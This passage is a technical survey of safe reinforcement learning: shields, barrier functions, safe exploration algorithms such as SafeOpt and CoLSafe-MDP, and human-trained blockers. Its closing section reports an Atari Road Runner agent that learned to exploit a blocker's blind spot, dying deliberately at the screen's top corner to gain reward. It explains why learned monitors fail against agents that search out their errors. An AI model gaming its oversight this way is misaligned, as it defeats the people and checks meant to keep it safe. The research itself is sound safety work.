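Suppose each moving step on the slippery floor has a 10% chance of a one-cell skid. With 8 free cells, speed 3 leaves 2 cells to spare, so the vehicle goes over only if it skids on all three steps. The probability of this is 0.1³ = 0.001. The risk is 0 at speed 2 and 1 at speed 4. With a threshold of δ = 0.01, the shield allows speeds 2 and 3, whereas the shield designed for a skid on every step allowed only speed 2. If no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky ones.

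The designer also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. Over unlimited time, even an event that is very unlikely at each step will almost certainly happen, so every action would look unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a period such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

The risk calculation assumes that the agent will behave safely after the current action, so an agent can exceed the risk limit by repeatedly taking risks that are each acceptable alone. In an example from the 2025 review, action A is harmless, action B fails with probability 0.1, and the limit is a 0.1 chance of failure over four steps. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on, and it allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that chooses B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

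Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap with a violation budget that carries over from step to step. The agent starts with a budget equal to the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. After each action, the average of the next states' budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. A failed state counts as 1. In the example, B fails with probability 0.1, so choosing it once uses up 0.1 × 1, the whole of a 0.1 budget. The surviving state then has a budget of 0, and the shield allows only A from then on.

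### Moving a continuous action to the nearest safe one

Speeds 2, 3 and 4 are separate choices, but motors and cooling systems take any value in a range, so a shield can't list all the safe actions. The 2018 method of Dalal and colleagues changes an unsafe action as little as possible. It starts with a safety signal c(s), such as a temperature that must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network g learns from recorded steps how strongly each part of the action affects the signal, giving the prediction

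c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

If the agent proposes action μ, the correction is

a\* = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (gᵀμ + c − C)/(gᵀg)).

The numerator of λ is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the limit. If the prediction is within the limit, λ is 0 and the action does not change.

For example, suppose a data-centre controller sets the changes in computing load and cooling. The temperature is 26 °C, the limit is 27 °C and g = (2, −1), so one unit of load adds 2 degrees and one unit of cooling removes 1. The agent proposes one more unit of load and no more cooling, μ = (1, 0), which would bring the temperature to 28 °C. Then λ = 1/5, and the corrected action is (0.6, 0.2). This adds less load than the agent proposed and a little cooling, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 27 °C.

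The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time and that some safe action exists. It also looks only one step ahead, like the check that wrongly allowed speed 4 before the ledge. Dalal and colleagues compensated with safety margins. In one task, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the correction began when it left the range from 0.1 to 0.9. Such a margin is enough for a slow system, but the ledge vehicle would need one that covers the 6 cells it still needs for braking after one step at speed 4.

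With the correction in place, the agents had no violations in any of ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. Agents that were only penalized near the boundaries had many. But the count excludes a preliminary phase in which each task's network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions, and an episode ended whenever the agent broke a limit. On a real machine, the data for this phase would have to come from existing logs, or from trials with a backup controller that takes over at a conservative limit.

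#### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have another way to look ahead without listing every state. A control barrier function h(s) is positive or zero in states from which the system can stay safe, and negative elsewhere. The controller accepts an action only if

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero, it can shrink towards zero but never drop below it. Ni and Kamgarpour's logarithmic barrier limited a policy's expected cost, whereas this condition applies to every single action.

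For the delivery robot, h can be the distance to the top step minus the stopping distance, x − v²/(2b), where b is the robot's maximum deceleration. If the robot is 3 metres from the step, moves at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², then h = 3 − 1.125 = 1.875. With η = 0.2, the next value of h must be at least 1.5. In a quarter of a second at that speed, the robot covers 0.375 metres, which lowers h to exactly 1.5, so it may keep its speed. Over the next quarter of a second, the minimum is 1.2 and keeping its speed would lower h to 1.125, so the robot has to start braking gently about 2.6 metres from the step instead of braking hard at the last moment.

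This function works because full braking leaves h unchanged, so the robot always has at least one acceptable action. Finding such a function is much harder for a walking robot, whose balance depends on many joints. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2019 method by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues that builds barrier functions into reinforcement learning for continuous control.

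Any method for continuous actions fails if the rules leave no safe action. A robot that must stay 2 metres from the stairs and 1 metre from people has no move that obeys both rules if somebody corners it. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a designer can verify in advance that a shield for continuous states and actions will have a safe action in every state, even when a rule depends on the past, such as one against driving in loops.

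### Learned safety critics

A designer who can't write down a model can train a safety critic, a program that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation. The critic learns these estimates much as Q-learning learns values. After each recorded step, the estimate moves towards 1 if a violation occurred and otherwise towards the estimate for the next state and action. The shield then blocks any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. A similar blocker can be trained on an overseer's judgements instead of recorded violations.

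The critic's estimates are valid only for the agent's behavior in the training data. A vehicle that never brakes will go over the ledge at any speed, so a critic trained on its trips would rate even speed 1 as dangerous. A critic trained on a careful driver's trips may miss the danger of speed 4, because those trips include few accidents.

One remedy is to make the critic overestimate danger on purpose. According to VentureBeat, a method of this kind from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of California, Berkeley needed only a signal that a catastrophic failure had happened. It reduced failures during training on simulated tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Its developers warned that it would fail on difficult tasks, such as those where the agent has trouble staying stable, unless the designer added further assumptions.

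### Fallback policies on walking robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google tested a fallback policy on a physical 12.7 kg four-legged robot. A learning policy controlled the robot until it came close to falling. The team counted the robot as close to falling if its body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled faster than a set limit. A recovery policy then took over and tried to bring the robot back to a balanced stand.

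The learner lost one point of reward for every step the recovery policy controlled, which created an incentive to stay away from the limits. The table shows the results of training on the real robot.

| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps controlled by the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to near 0% | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
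| Walk with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round of training | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | From about 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps without falling |

The count of four falls comes from Google's own summary of the work, *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022). The learner learned to walk almost without help on the energy task, but on the balancing task it still needed help for two-thirds of the steps, even though the team had trained it in simulation first.

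The team also tried a safety critic on the second task, trained in simulation on the behaviour of a policy that sought out violations. On the real robot, the critic switched control to the recovery policy for 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for the fixed limits. The robot did not fall with either method in the first round of training, but the critic left the learner little chance to practise.

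These results depended on a lot of existing engineering. A conventional controller calculated the force for each motor, and the learner only adjusted settings such as step frequency and foot position. The recovery policy on the real robot was also a conventional controller, because it worked better there than a learned one. The team had adjusted the limits on the robot beforehand, using random actions.

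The method is also designed to run a check before the learner gets control back. A simplified physics model predicts whether the learner would keep the robot within the limits for a chosen number of steps. The real robot's computer was too slow for this, so the recovery policy instead kept control for one second.

In simulation, the team measured how much extra caution reduced the reward. Looking 20 steps ahead instead of none cut the falls on the narrow-footed walk from 551 to 204, while the reward dropped only from 1,517 to 1,433. Tightening the limits on sideways motion cut the falls from 335 to 275, but the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677. Results varied considerably between runs, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern, which is that looking further ahead prevented many more falls and reduced the reward much less.

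Wendl and colleagues' 2026 race car also switched between a learner and a fallback, but it did so based on estimated cost. The walking robot's limits, by contrast, were fixed and could not loosen as the robot gained experience.

### What a shield costs

Someone has to build the model before learning starts. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom used shields, although the theory is well developed. Building a shield required expertise in a specialised modelling language, and existing software did not connect easily to the usual training programs. Their 2026 tool, TempestPy, connects to these programs and automatically generates models for a family of simple grid worlds. For any other environment, the designer still has to write the model and a program that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Könighofer and colleagues describe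 the first applications of shields to robotics and autonomous driving as recent.

Computation is another obstacle. The backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, but models grow quickly. A vehicle with 100 possible positions and 10 speeds has 1,000 states. A second vehicle brings the total to a million, and a third to a billion. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the robot's destination. According to the 2025 review, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones.

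The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the ledge vehicle's map shows 8 free cells but there are only 5, the shield will allow speed 3, which needs 6. The review adds that a shield can't ensure that a camera system identifies an object correctly. Even a correct shield can be hard to check by eye, because people often find its automatically computed decisions difficult to interpret (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

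A model estimated from data has errors. If an action has caused no accidents in the data, as with the delivery robot's polished floor, its estimated risk is zero, and a shield that uses this estimate will always allow it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range of probabilities that fit the data and build the shield for the worst case in that range. After 100 trials without an accident, a 95% interval runs from 0 to about 3.6%, so a shield with a 1% threshold blocks the action. The shield would allow the action after about 370 accident-free trials. If a model has 1,000 such probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, each needs about 1,050 accident-free trials to meet the 1% threshold.

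The experiments compared both approaches on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. Shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when data were scarce. The worst-case shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward until samples were plentiful, and in some cases there was too little data to build a shield. The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. Collecting them on a real robot would require taking the unsafe actions that the shield is supposed to prevent.

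A cautious shield can also keep the agent from finding the best policy, however long it trains. In the 2025 review's second drone demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour around a building. Shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

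A designer can start with a strict shield and relax it as data come in. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that updates both the model and the shield while the agent learns. The agent then has to gather data on actions that the shield does not yet allow, which puts safety and exploration in conflict again. The simple argument for convergence also no longer applies, because it relied on a fixed shield.

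## Exploring outward from states known to be safe

Building a shield before training requires a model of the hazard. Without such a model, an agent can still explore safely if the danger increases gradually from one state to the next. It starts in states that the designer knows to be safe and measures how safe they are. It then works out how much worse nearby states could be and enters only those that would be safe even in the worst case. New measurements there let it go a little further.

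### Certifying nearby states

Suppose the delivery robot has to learn its way around a lawn that gets steeper downhill. Each state s has a safety value g(s), here the margin left before the robot tips over, and the robot must keep g(s) at or above a threshold h. It isn't given g, but it can measure the value where it stands, with some error. The designer supplies a constant L, the most g can change per metre.

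If the measurements show that g is at least l(s′) at a state s′, then g is at least l(s′) − L·d at any state a distance d from s′. The robot certifies every state where this lower bound is at least h. For example, if h = 0, L = 1 and g is at least 2.0 at the robot's current state, the robot certifies every state within 2 metres.

The certificate depends on L being right. If g can really fall by 2 per metre, then g may be 2.0 − 3.0 = −1 at a state 1.5 metres away. The robot would certify that state, drive there and tip over.

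Measurement error limits how far the robot can get. Suppose g starts at 2.0 and falls by 0.5 per metre, so the lawn becomes dangerous after 4 metres. The robot allows for a fall of up to 1 per metre, and each of its lower bounds is 0.2 below the true value. The first bound is 1.8, so the robot can drive 1.8 metres. The bound there is 0.9, so it can drive another 0.9 metres, to 2.7 metres. Each advance is half as long as the one before, and the robot never gets past 3.6 metres. A coarse map stops the robot sooner. If it can stop only at one-metre marks, it needs a lower bound of at least 1 to certify that the next mark is safe. At 2 metres its bound is 0.8, so it goes no further, although the mark at 3 metres is safe.

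The robot also needs an upper bound, u(s′), to decide where to measure next. The optimistic safe set contains the states it could certify as safe if every true value were at its upper bound. The robot may enter only the pessimistic safe set, which uses the lower bounds instead. If the bounds at its present state are 2.0 and 3.5, the pessimistic set extends 2 metres and the optimistic set 3.5 metres. With better measurements, the robot could certify the ground in between.

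### Getting there and back

A flat crater floor passes the slope test everywhere, but a rover that drives down into the crater may be unable to climb out. A safe ledge is equally useless if every path to it crosses a steep slope. A state therefore has to meet three conditions before it joins the pessimistic set:

- Its worst-case safety value is at least h.
- The agent can reach it in one step from a state already in the set. This is reachability.
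- From there, the agent can get back to the earlier set along states whose worst-case values also pass. This is returnability.

Returnability comes from Moldovan and Abbeel, who defined it for whole policies. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy gets it home with probability at least δ. The same return policy has to work in all the worlds the agent considers likely. If the agent doesn't know whether the left or the right door leads home, and the wrong one is fatal, it isn't enough that one of them leads home.

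They also showed that a list of safe states is not always enough, because an action may be acceptable once but too dangerous if the agent keeps taking it. A probabilistic shield can allow the same kind of repeated risk. Later methods that certify individual states mostly avoid this problem by assuming that each action has one known result.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. In a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, a rover that ignored safety soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that rover, one with a required return probability of 0.98 learned about 2.4 times as much about the terrain, measured by the reduction in the map's uncertainty, and one with a required probability of 0.70 learned about 11 times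 as much. Requiring a return probability of 1 made safe exploration impossible.

### SafeOpt and Gaussian processes

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, applied the outward expansion to a simpler problem. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, has to find a good setting, such as a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, without ever trying one whose result is below the threshold. The problem is simpler because SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, without needing a path to it from the current one.

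SafeOpt gets its bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every point. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. Suppose that before any measurement the robot's safety value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and that the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/8). The robot then measures 2.0 at its current position, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. One metre away, the estimate is 1.75 and the lower bound, two standard deviations below it, is 0.79. Two metres away, the estimate is 1.20 and the lower bound is −0.39. With a safety threshold of 0, only the first of these two points passes.

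At each round, SafeOpt considers two groups of certified settings: potential maximisers, which might be the best found so far, and potential expanders, which might let SafeOpt certify new settings if it measured them again. It tries the setting in either group with the widest interval between its bounds. Suppose setting A has bounds of 1.0 and 3.0, B has 2.2 and 2.8, and C has 0.5 and 1.9. C can't be the best, because its upper bound is below B's lower bound, but it may be an expander. A has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries A.

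Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and finds one close to the best it could safely reach. A better setting may exist beyond a dangerous region, but no algorithm with the same information could show that it is safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small flying robot, starting from settings that already worked.

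#### Adding paths

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* extended SafeOpt to agents that have to travel between states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, certifies a state only if the agent can also reach it safely and return safely to states already certified. The agent then takes the shortest certified path to the most uncertain expander, a state whose measurement could enlarge the certified set. With high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and the algorithm certifies every state that can be safely reached, up to a chosen measurement accuracy.

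The simulated test used a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill and a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the designers set the limit at 25° to leave a margin. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version without the returnability check soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked returnability but not slopes treated the whole area as drivable, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

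The test used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. They were intended to provide safety in each round, not over the whole run, so small risks could add up on a long mission.

SafeMDP only maps the safe area. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a second phase in which the agent maximises reward inside that area. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, can also stop mapping early. It plans using the lowest plausible reward for every certified state and the highest for every other state that might still be safe. If the best plan is still to stay inside the certified area, the agent has no reason to expand it further.

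### CoLSafe-MDP

The standard Gaussian process calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) present CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm that keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average.

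#### The estimator and its bound

The average, known as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, is

ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, sᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(s, sᵢ),

where yᵢ is the measurement taken at state sᵢ and K is its weight. Measurements more than a chosen distance λ from s have a weight of zero. In the tests, all the others had the same weight, so ĝ(s) was the plain average of the measurements within λ.

For each state, the agent stores the total and count of the measurements taken within a distance λ, so it never has to go back over old data. If three measurements total 3.0 and a fourth of 1.4 arrives, the new average is 4.4/4 = 1.1. The agent updates only the states within λ of the new measurement, so an update takes the same time however long the agent has been running.

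With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within β(s) of the true value at every state and every step, where

β(s) = Lλ + (σ/κ)·√(1 + ν)·√(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + ν)/δ)).

Here σ bounds the measurement noise, |S| is the number of states, κ is the sum of the weights at s, and ν is the sum of their squares. If every measurement within λ of s has weight 1, κ and ν both equal the number of those measurements. The first term allows for the distance between s and the measurements, since a value measured up to λ away can differ from the value at s by as much as Lλ. The second term allows for noise.

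The grid test used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 states, which gives these bounds:

| Measurements within λ | Bound β(s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.08 |

More data cannot reduce the bound below Lλ. A smaller λ lowers this floor, but fewer measurements then count towards each estimate.

#### Two phases and two guarantees

In the first phase, the agent looks for expanders, which here are certified states with an action leading to a state that is only in the optimistic set. It picks the expander with the widest interval, travels there through certified states and takes measurements. If there are no expanders, it measures the most uncertain certified state. The phase ends when every certified state's interval is at most 2β̄ wide, where β̄ is an accuracy, greater than Lλ, that the designer chooses.

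In the second phase, the agent stays inside the certified set and maximises reward. It assumes each state's reward is at its upper bound, so it visits states that might have high rewards and corrects its estimates if they don't.

By the safety theorem, the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state in either phase is at least 1 − δ. The proof works outward from the starting set. If the states certified so far are safe and the bounds hold, L guarantees that every newly certified state is safe too.

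A second theorem guarantees that, after the first phase, the policy's value is at most 2β̄/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy restricted to the safe space. The proof covers only the certified set, so the guarantee doesn't account for better rewards in safe areas the agent failed to certify. The margin is also wide. With the test's settings, β̄ must exceed 0.08 and γ is 0.99, so the permitted loss is more than 16, compared with a highest possible value of 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

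The first phase always ends, with a worst-case limit equal to the number of states times the number of measurements each state needs times the longest trip between certified states. For β̄ = 0.10 on an open 20 by 20 grid, this limit is about 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues expect the agent to finish sooner, because measuring one state also improves the estimates for its neighbours.

The guarantees require a finite set of states and a safe starting set. The designer must also know where every action leads, how large the noise can be, and a value of L that is valid for both safety and reward. The guarantees therefore don't cover a rover that sometimes slides downhill, because its actions don't always lead to the same place. Murali and colleagues avoid a further assumption made by Wachi and Sui, a bound on a more technical measure of smoothness that is harder to estimate from data.

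#### Tests on grids and Martian terrain

On 20 by 20 grids with random rewards and safety values, CoLSafe-MDP's computing time stayed nearly flat as the number of iterations rose from 50 to 300, while SNO-MDP's grew steeply. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to expand its safe set, but each iteration ran so quickly that the method certified states as safe faster in real time. Both methods found similar rewards without violating the safety constraint.

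The second test used a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, with random rewards. Cells with slopes above 29°, about one-sixth of the total, were unsafe.

| Measure | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Violations while exploring | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time, first phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
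| Computing time, second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds "nearly three times as many safe states" comes from the first row, where 1,979/674 is about 2.9. But a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and about 1,330 of them are safe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different safe cells. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ratio may still be meaningful if states were counted the same way for both methods, but it doesn't show what share of the terrain either method certified as safe.

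The comparison also favours CoLSafe-MDP because this version of SNO-MDP stops expanding its safe set when it estimates that there is no more reward to gain, so its smaller safe set is partly intended. Its lower reward suggests that it stopped too soon here, though Murali and colleagues had to change its published settings to reproduce its earlier results. The evidence on computing time is stronger, because the difference follows from how the two estimators work and appeared in both tests.

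The terrain test reused L = 0.08 from the random grids. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, the ground must take at least seven cells to change from level to 29°. Murali and colleagues do not report checking this on the real terrain, so zero violations in one test is encouraging but doesn't show that the theorem applied. The same constant also makes the rover cautious, because certifying the next cell requires a margin of 0.08 for the bound and another 0.08 for the distance. Even with unlimited data, the rover can't expand from a cell with an estimated slope above about 21.5°.

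### Continuous systems

A grid isn't practical for a machine with many moving parts, because ten values for each of six variables already make a million states. Two recent methods certify control policies as safe instead of individual states.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) considers systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The designer supplies at least one control setting that keeps the system safe and leaves it where someone can reset it. The algorithm runs a setting several times and estimates the probability that the system remains safe and the probability that it ends in a state that allows a reset. It then tries the most uncertain setting for which the lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough. Because the system can be reset, the algorithm doesn't need to ensure that it can return to a known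 safe state on its own.

Their bounds also depend on how smooth the system is. If the designer doesn't know how smooth it is, Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend assuming it is rougher than it probably is, which keeps exploration safe but slows it down.

#### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected total cost of an episode. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws many possible versions of the machine's physics from a Gaussian process. A policy counts as safe only if its predicted cost in every version is within the budget, which is reduced slightly as a margin. Suppose the algorithm reduces a budget of 10 to 8. If three versions predict costs of 4, 7 and 9 for a policy, the agent can't use it yet. After more episodes, the algorithm moves the versions closer to the data. If the highest prediction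 falls to 7.5, the agent can use the policy.

This works if at least one version is close to the real machine. Vignola and colleagues calculate how many versions make that likely, and the number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With plausible values for the other quantities in their formula, 95% confidence could take about 66,000 versions for two variables and 1.5 billion for four. They report that far fewer were enough in practice, but using fewer means losing the guarantee.

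The algorithm also requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of new information. If the policy with the highest estimated reward already does so, the agent doesn't explore further. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the minimum. With high probability, the final policy is then close to the best one the agent could reach through a continuous series of safe changes. The agent may be unable to reach a better policy if every route to it passes through unsafe ones.

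In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart while staying within its budget in every episode. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, as Wendl and colleagues had done, starting from recorded trips. Over three training runs, the car stayed within its budget and earned more reward than it had with its starting policy. The theorem does not cover this result because SBSRL used neural networks for the car instead of a Gaussian process. Like Wendl and colleagues' method, SBSRL restarts after every episode and limits only the expected cost.

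### Good actions that cannot be undone

A robot that must always be able to return cannot take useful irreversible actions, such as handing over a parcel, as Ray and colleagues objected. This requirement is a bigger problem in chemical production. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can often reset a batch reactor only early on, before irreversible reactions occur. If those reactions make the product, an agent restricted to settings that allow a reset never learns to make it.

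The designer can partly avoid this drawback by choosing what has to be reversible. The delivery robot needs a way back to the mail room, but it doesn't need to get the parcel back. If returnability applies only to the robot's position and battery charge, deliveries are allowed.

Other cases involve a real trade-off. Suppose a one-way door leads to a wing with its own charging station. A shield with an accurate map would let the robot through, because the robot could stay safe on the other side forever. A robot without a map can't tell this wing from one with no charger, so the returnability requirement rules out both. The objection is therefore strongest when the designer already knows what lies beyond the irreversible step. The designer can then check the wing and start a second exploration inside it. Where nobody knows, the robot has to give up the good wing to avoid the bad one.

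### Where the method fits and how it fails

Outward exploration suits hazards that get worse gradually and that the agent can measure before they do harm, such as slope, temperature or the strength of an electrical stimulus. It also requires a safe place to start. Some starting sets of safe states can never grow, as with Sridharan and Yoo's robot on a platform.

Abrupt hazards are the worst case. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* states that ensuring safety is impossible without prior knowledge, for example if the safety value can jump. A robot that measures only the slope beneath its wheels reads zero until it drives off the edge of a staircase, so it gets no warning. With a sensor that measures the distance to the edge, the safety value falls gradually as the robot approaches, but the designer has to think of stairs beforehand.

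The robot may be able to tell from its measurements that the constant L is too low. Suppose L = 1 and the noise is at most 0.1 per measurement. Two readings one metre apart can then differ by at most 1.2. If the robot reads 2.0 and then 0.4 a metre away, L is too low. The robot should stop, raise L and recalculate its safe set, which will shrink. Passing this check is only weak evidence that L is high enough, because the steepest ground may be in the part the robot hasn't visited.

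A safe set that stops growing is harmless but needs an explanation. If the optimistic set has shrunk to nearly the same size, the robot has probably reached a real hazard or the limit of where it can safely return from. If the optimistic set is still much larger, the cause may be noise, a coarse grid or an L that is too high. More measurements help with noise, but in CoLSafe-MDP they can't remove the Lλ term, so the designer has to reduce λ or justify a smaller L. Lowering L just to get the robot moving again would recreate the false certificate on the lawn.

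## Learning what is dangerous from a human overseer or an expert program

The delivery robot gets no warning of a staircase by measuring outward from safe ground. A person walking beside it can see that it is about to drive down the stairs and stop it, even if they couldn't list every situation in which it might fall. Each time they stop the robot, they also produce an example of a dangerous action. A program can learn from these examples to stop the robot without the person's help.

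### From overseer to blocker

In 2017, *Trial without Error* turned this idea into a procedure for training an agent without a single catastrophe:

1. At every step, the agent proposes an action, and a human overseer looks at the current state and the proposal.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. Any other action goes ahead.
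3. The computer records the state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.
4. A neural network, the blocker, learns from these records to predict the overseer's decisions.
5. Once the blocker predicts well on records held back from its training, the overseer leaves and the blocker checks every action from then on.

A catastrophe is any action that the overseer considers unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training, so nobody has to define catastrophes beforehand. For example, it is tolerable for a car to drive slowly while it learns, but not to hit a pedestrian.

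The blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A false alarm only slows the agent's learning, while a miss lets the catastrophe happen. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a very low threshold, at which the blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

A learned blocker comes with no proof of safety, unlike a shield computed from a model, and a good test score is weak evidence. In one of the experiments, the blocker learned from 120 examples of catastrophes. If it then caught all of 120 fresh examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an agent that attempted 1,000 catastrophes would cause about 25.

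The overseer also needs enough time to react, which rules out inherently fast tasks. The procedure works best for locally avoidable catastrophes, which a last-moment correction can prevent. To prevent the gas turbine's failure, an overseer would need to recognise the mistake while the reward was still rising.

### Three Atari games

The experiments used three Atari games. Losing these games does no harm, so the researchers chose an outcome in each one to treat as a catastrophe.

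| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent's next choice |

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the games down and watched every frame for 4.5 hours, then paused to train the blocker. After that, the games ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in place of the human overseers.

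Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but over 16 million frames the lower rate still adds up to 1,600 deaths.

The Pong blocker also worked on new agents. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different learning algorithms and network designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A designer can therefore use the overseer's time once and reuse the blocker for other agents.

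Blocking can also leave the blocker without examples of some dangers. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer had blocked its shots at the left barrier a few times, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples of all three barriers would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a game that can be reset.

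### Why penalties alone failed

To find out whether blocking was necessary, the researchers also trained agents with a penalty for catastrophes but no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

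In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once an agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its new data contain almost no examples of what happens there. Updates that improve its play elsewhere also change the weights it uses to evaluate that area. Eventually it rates the area as acceptable, enters it, receives the penalty and learns again to avoid it.

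The researchers tested this explanation by counting how often an agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker tried to enter the zone. They varied whether the agent kept learning, and whether it chose actions at random using its policy's probabilities or always took its top-rated action.

| Attempts per episode | Random choice | Top-rated action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

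With learning on, the attempts increased when the agent always took its top-rated action, so random choice was not the main cause. Turning learning off reduced the attempts under both ways of choosing actions. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3.

The blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, even when the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes. It is less clear whether other algorithms forget as badly. The Space Invaders agent also kept causing catastrophes when nobody blocked it, even though it stored old experience and trained on it again, which should help it remember. But its algorithm capped every reward and penalty at 1 point, so the penalty may just have been too small.

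### An agent that finds the blocker's mistakes

In the game Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at exactly the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. A blocker that recognised every death in advance would prevent this.

The first version of the blocker worked well for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, which chases it. This position looked different from the ones in the blocker's training data, and the blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger.

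Unlike an ordinary classifier's mistakes, the blocker's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. When the blocker misses a death that earns reward, the agent collects the reward and repeats what it did. The agent's random exploration is in effect a search for the blocker's errors, so a test on early records understates how often the blocker will fail later. The Pong blocker withstood an agent that sought out the forbidden zone, probably because entering the zone looks much the same every time.

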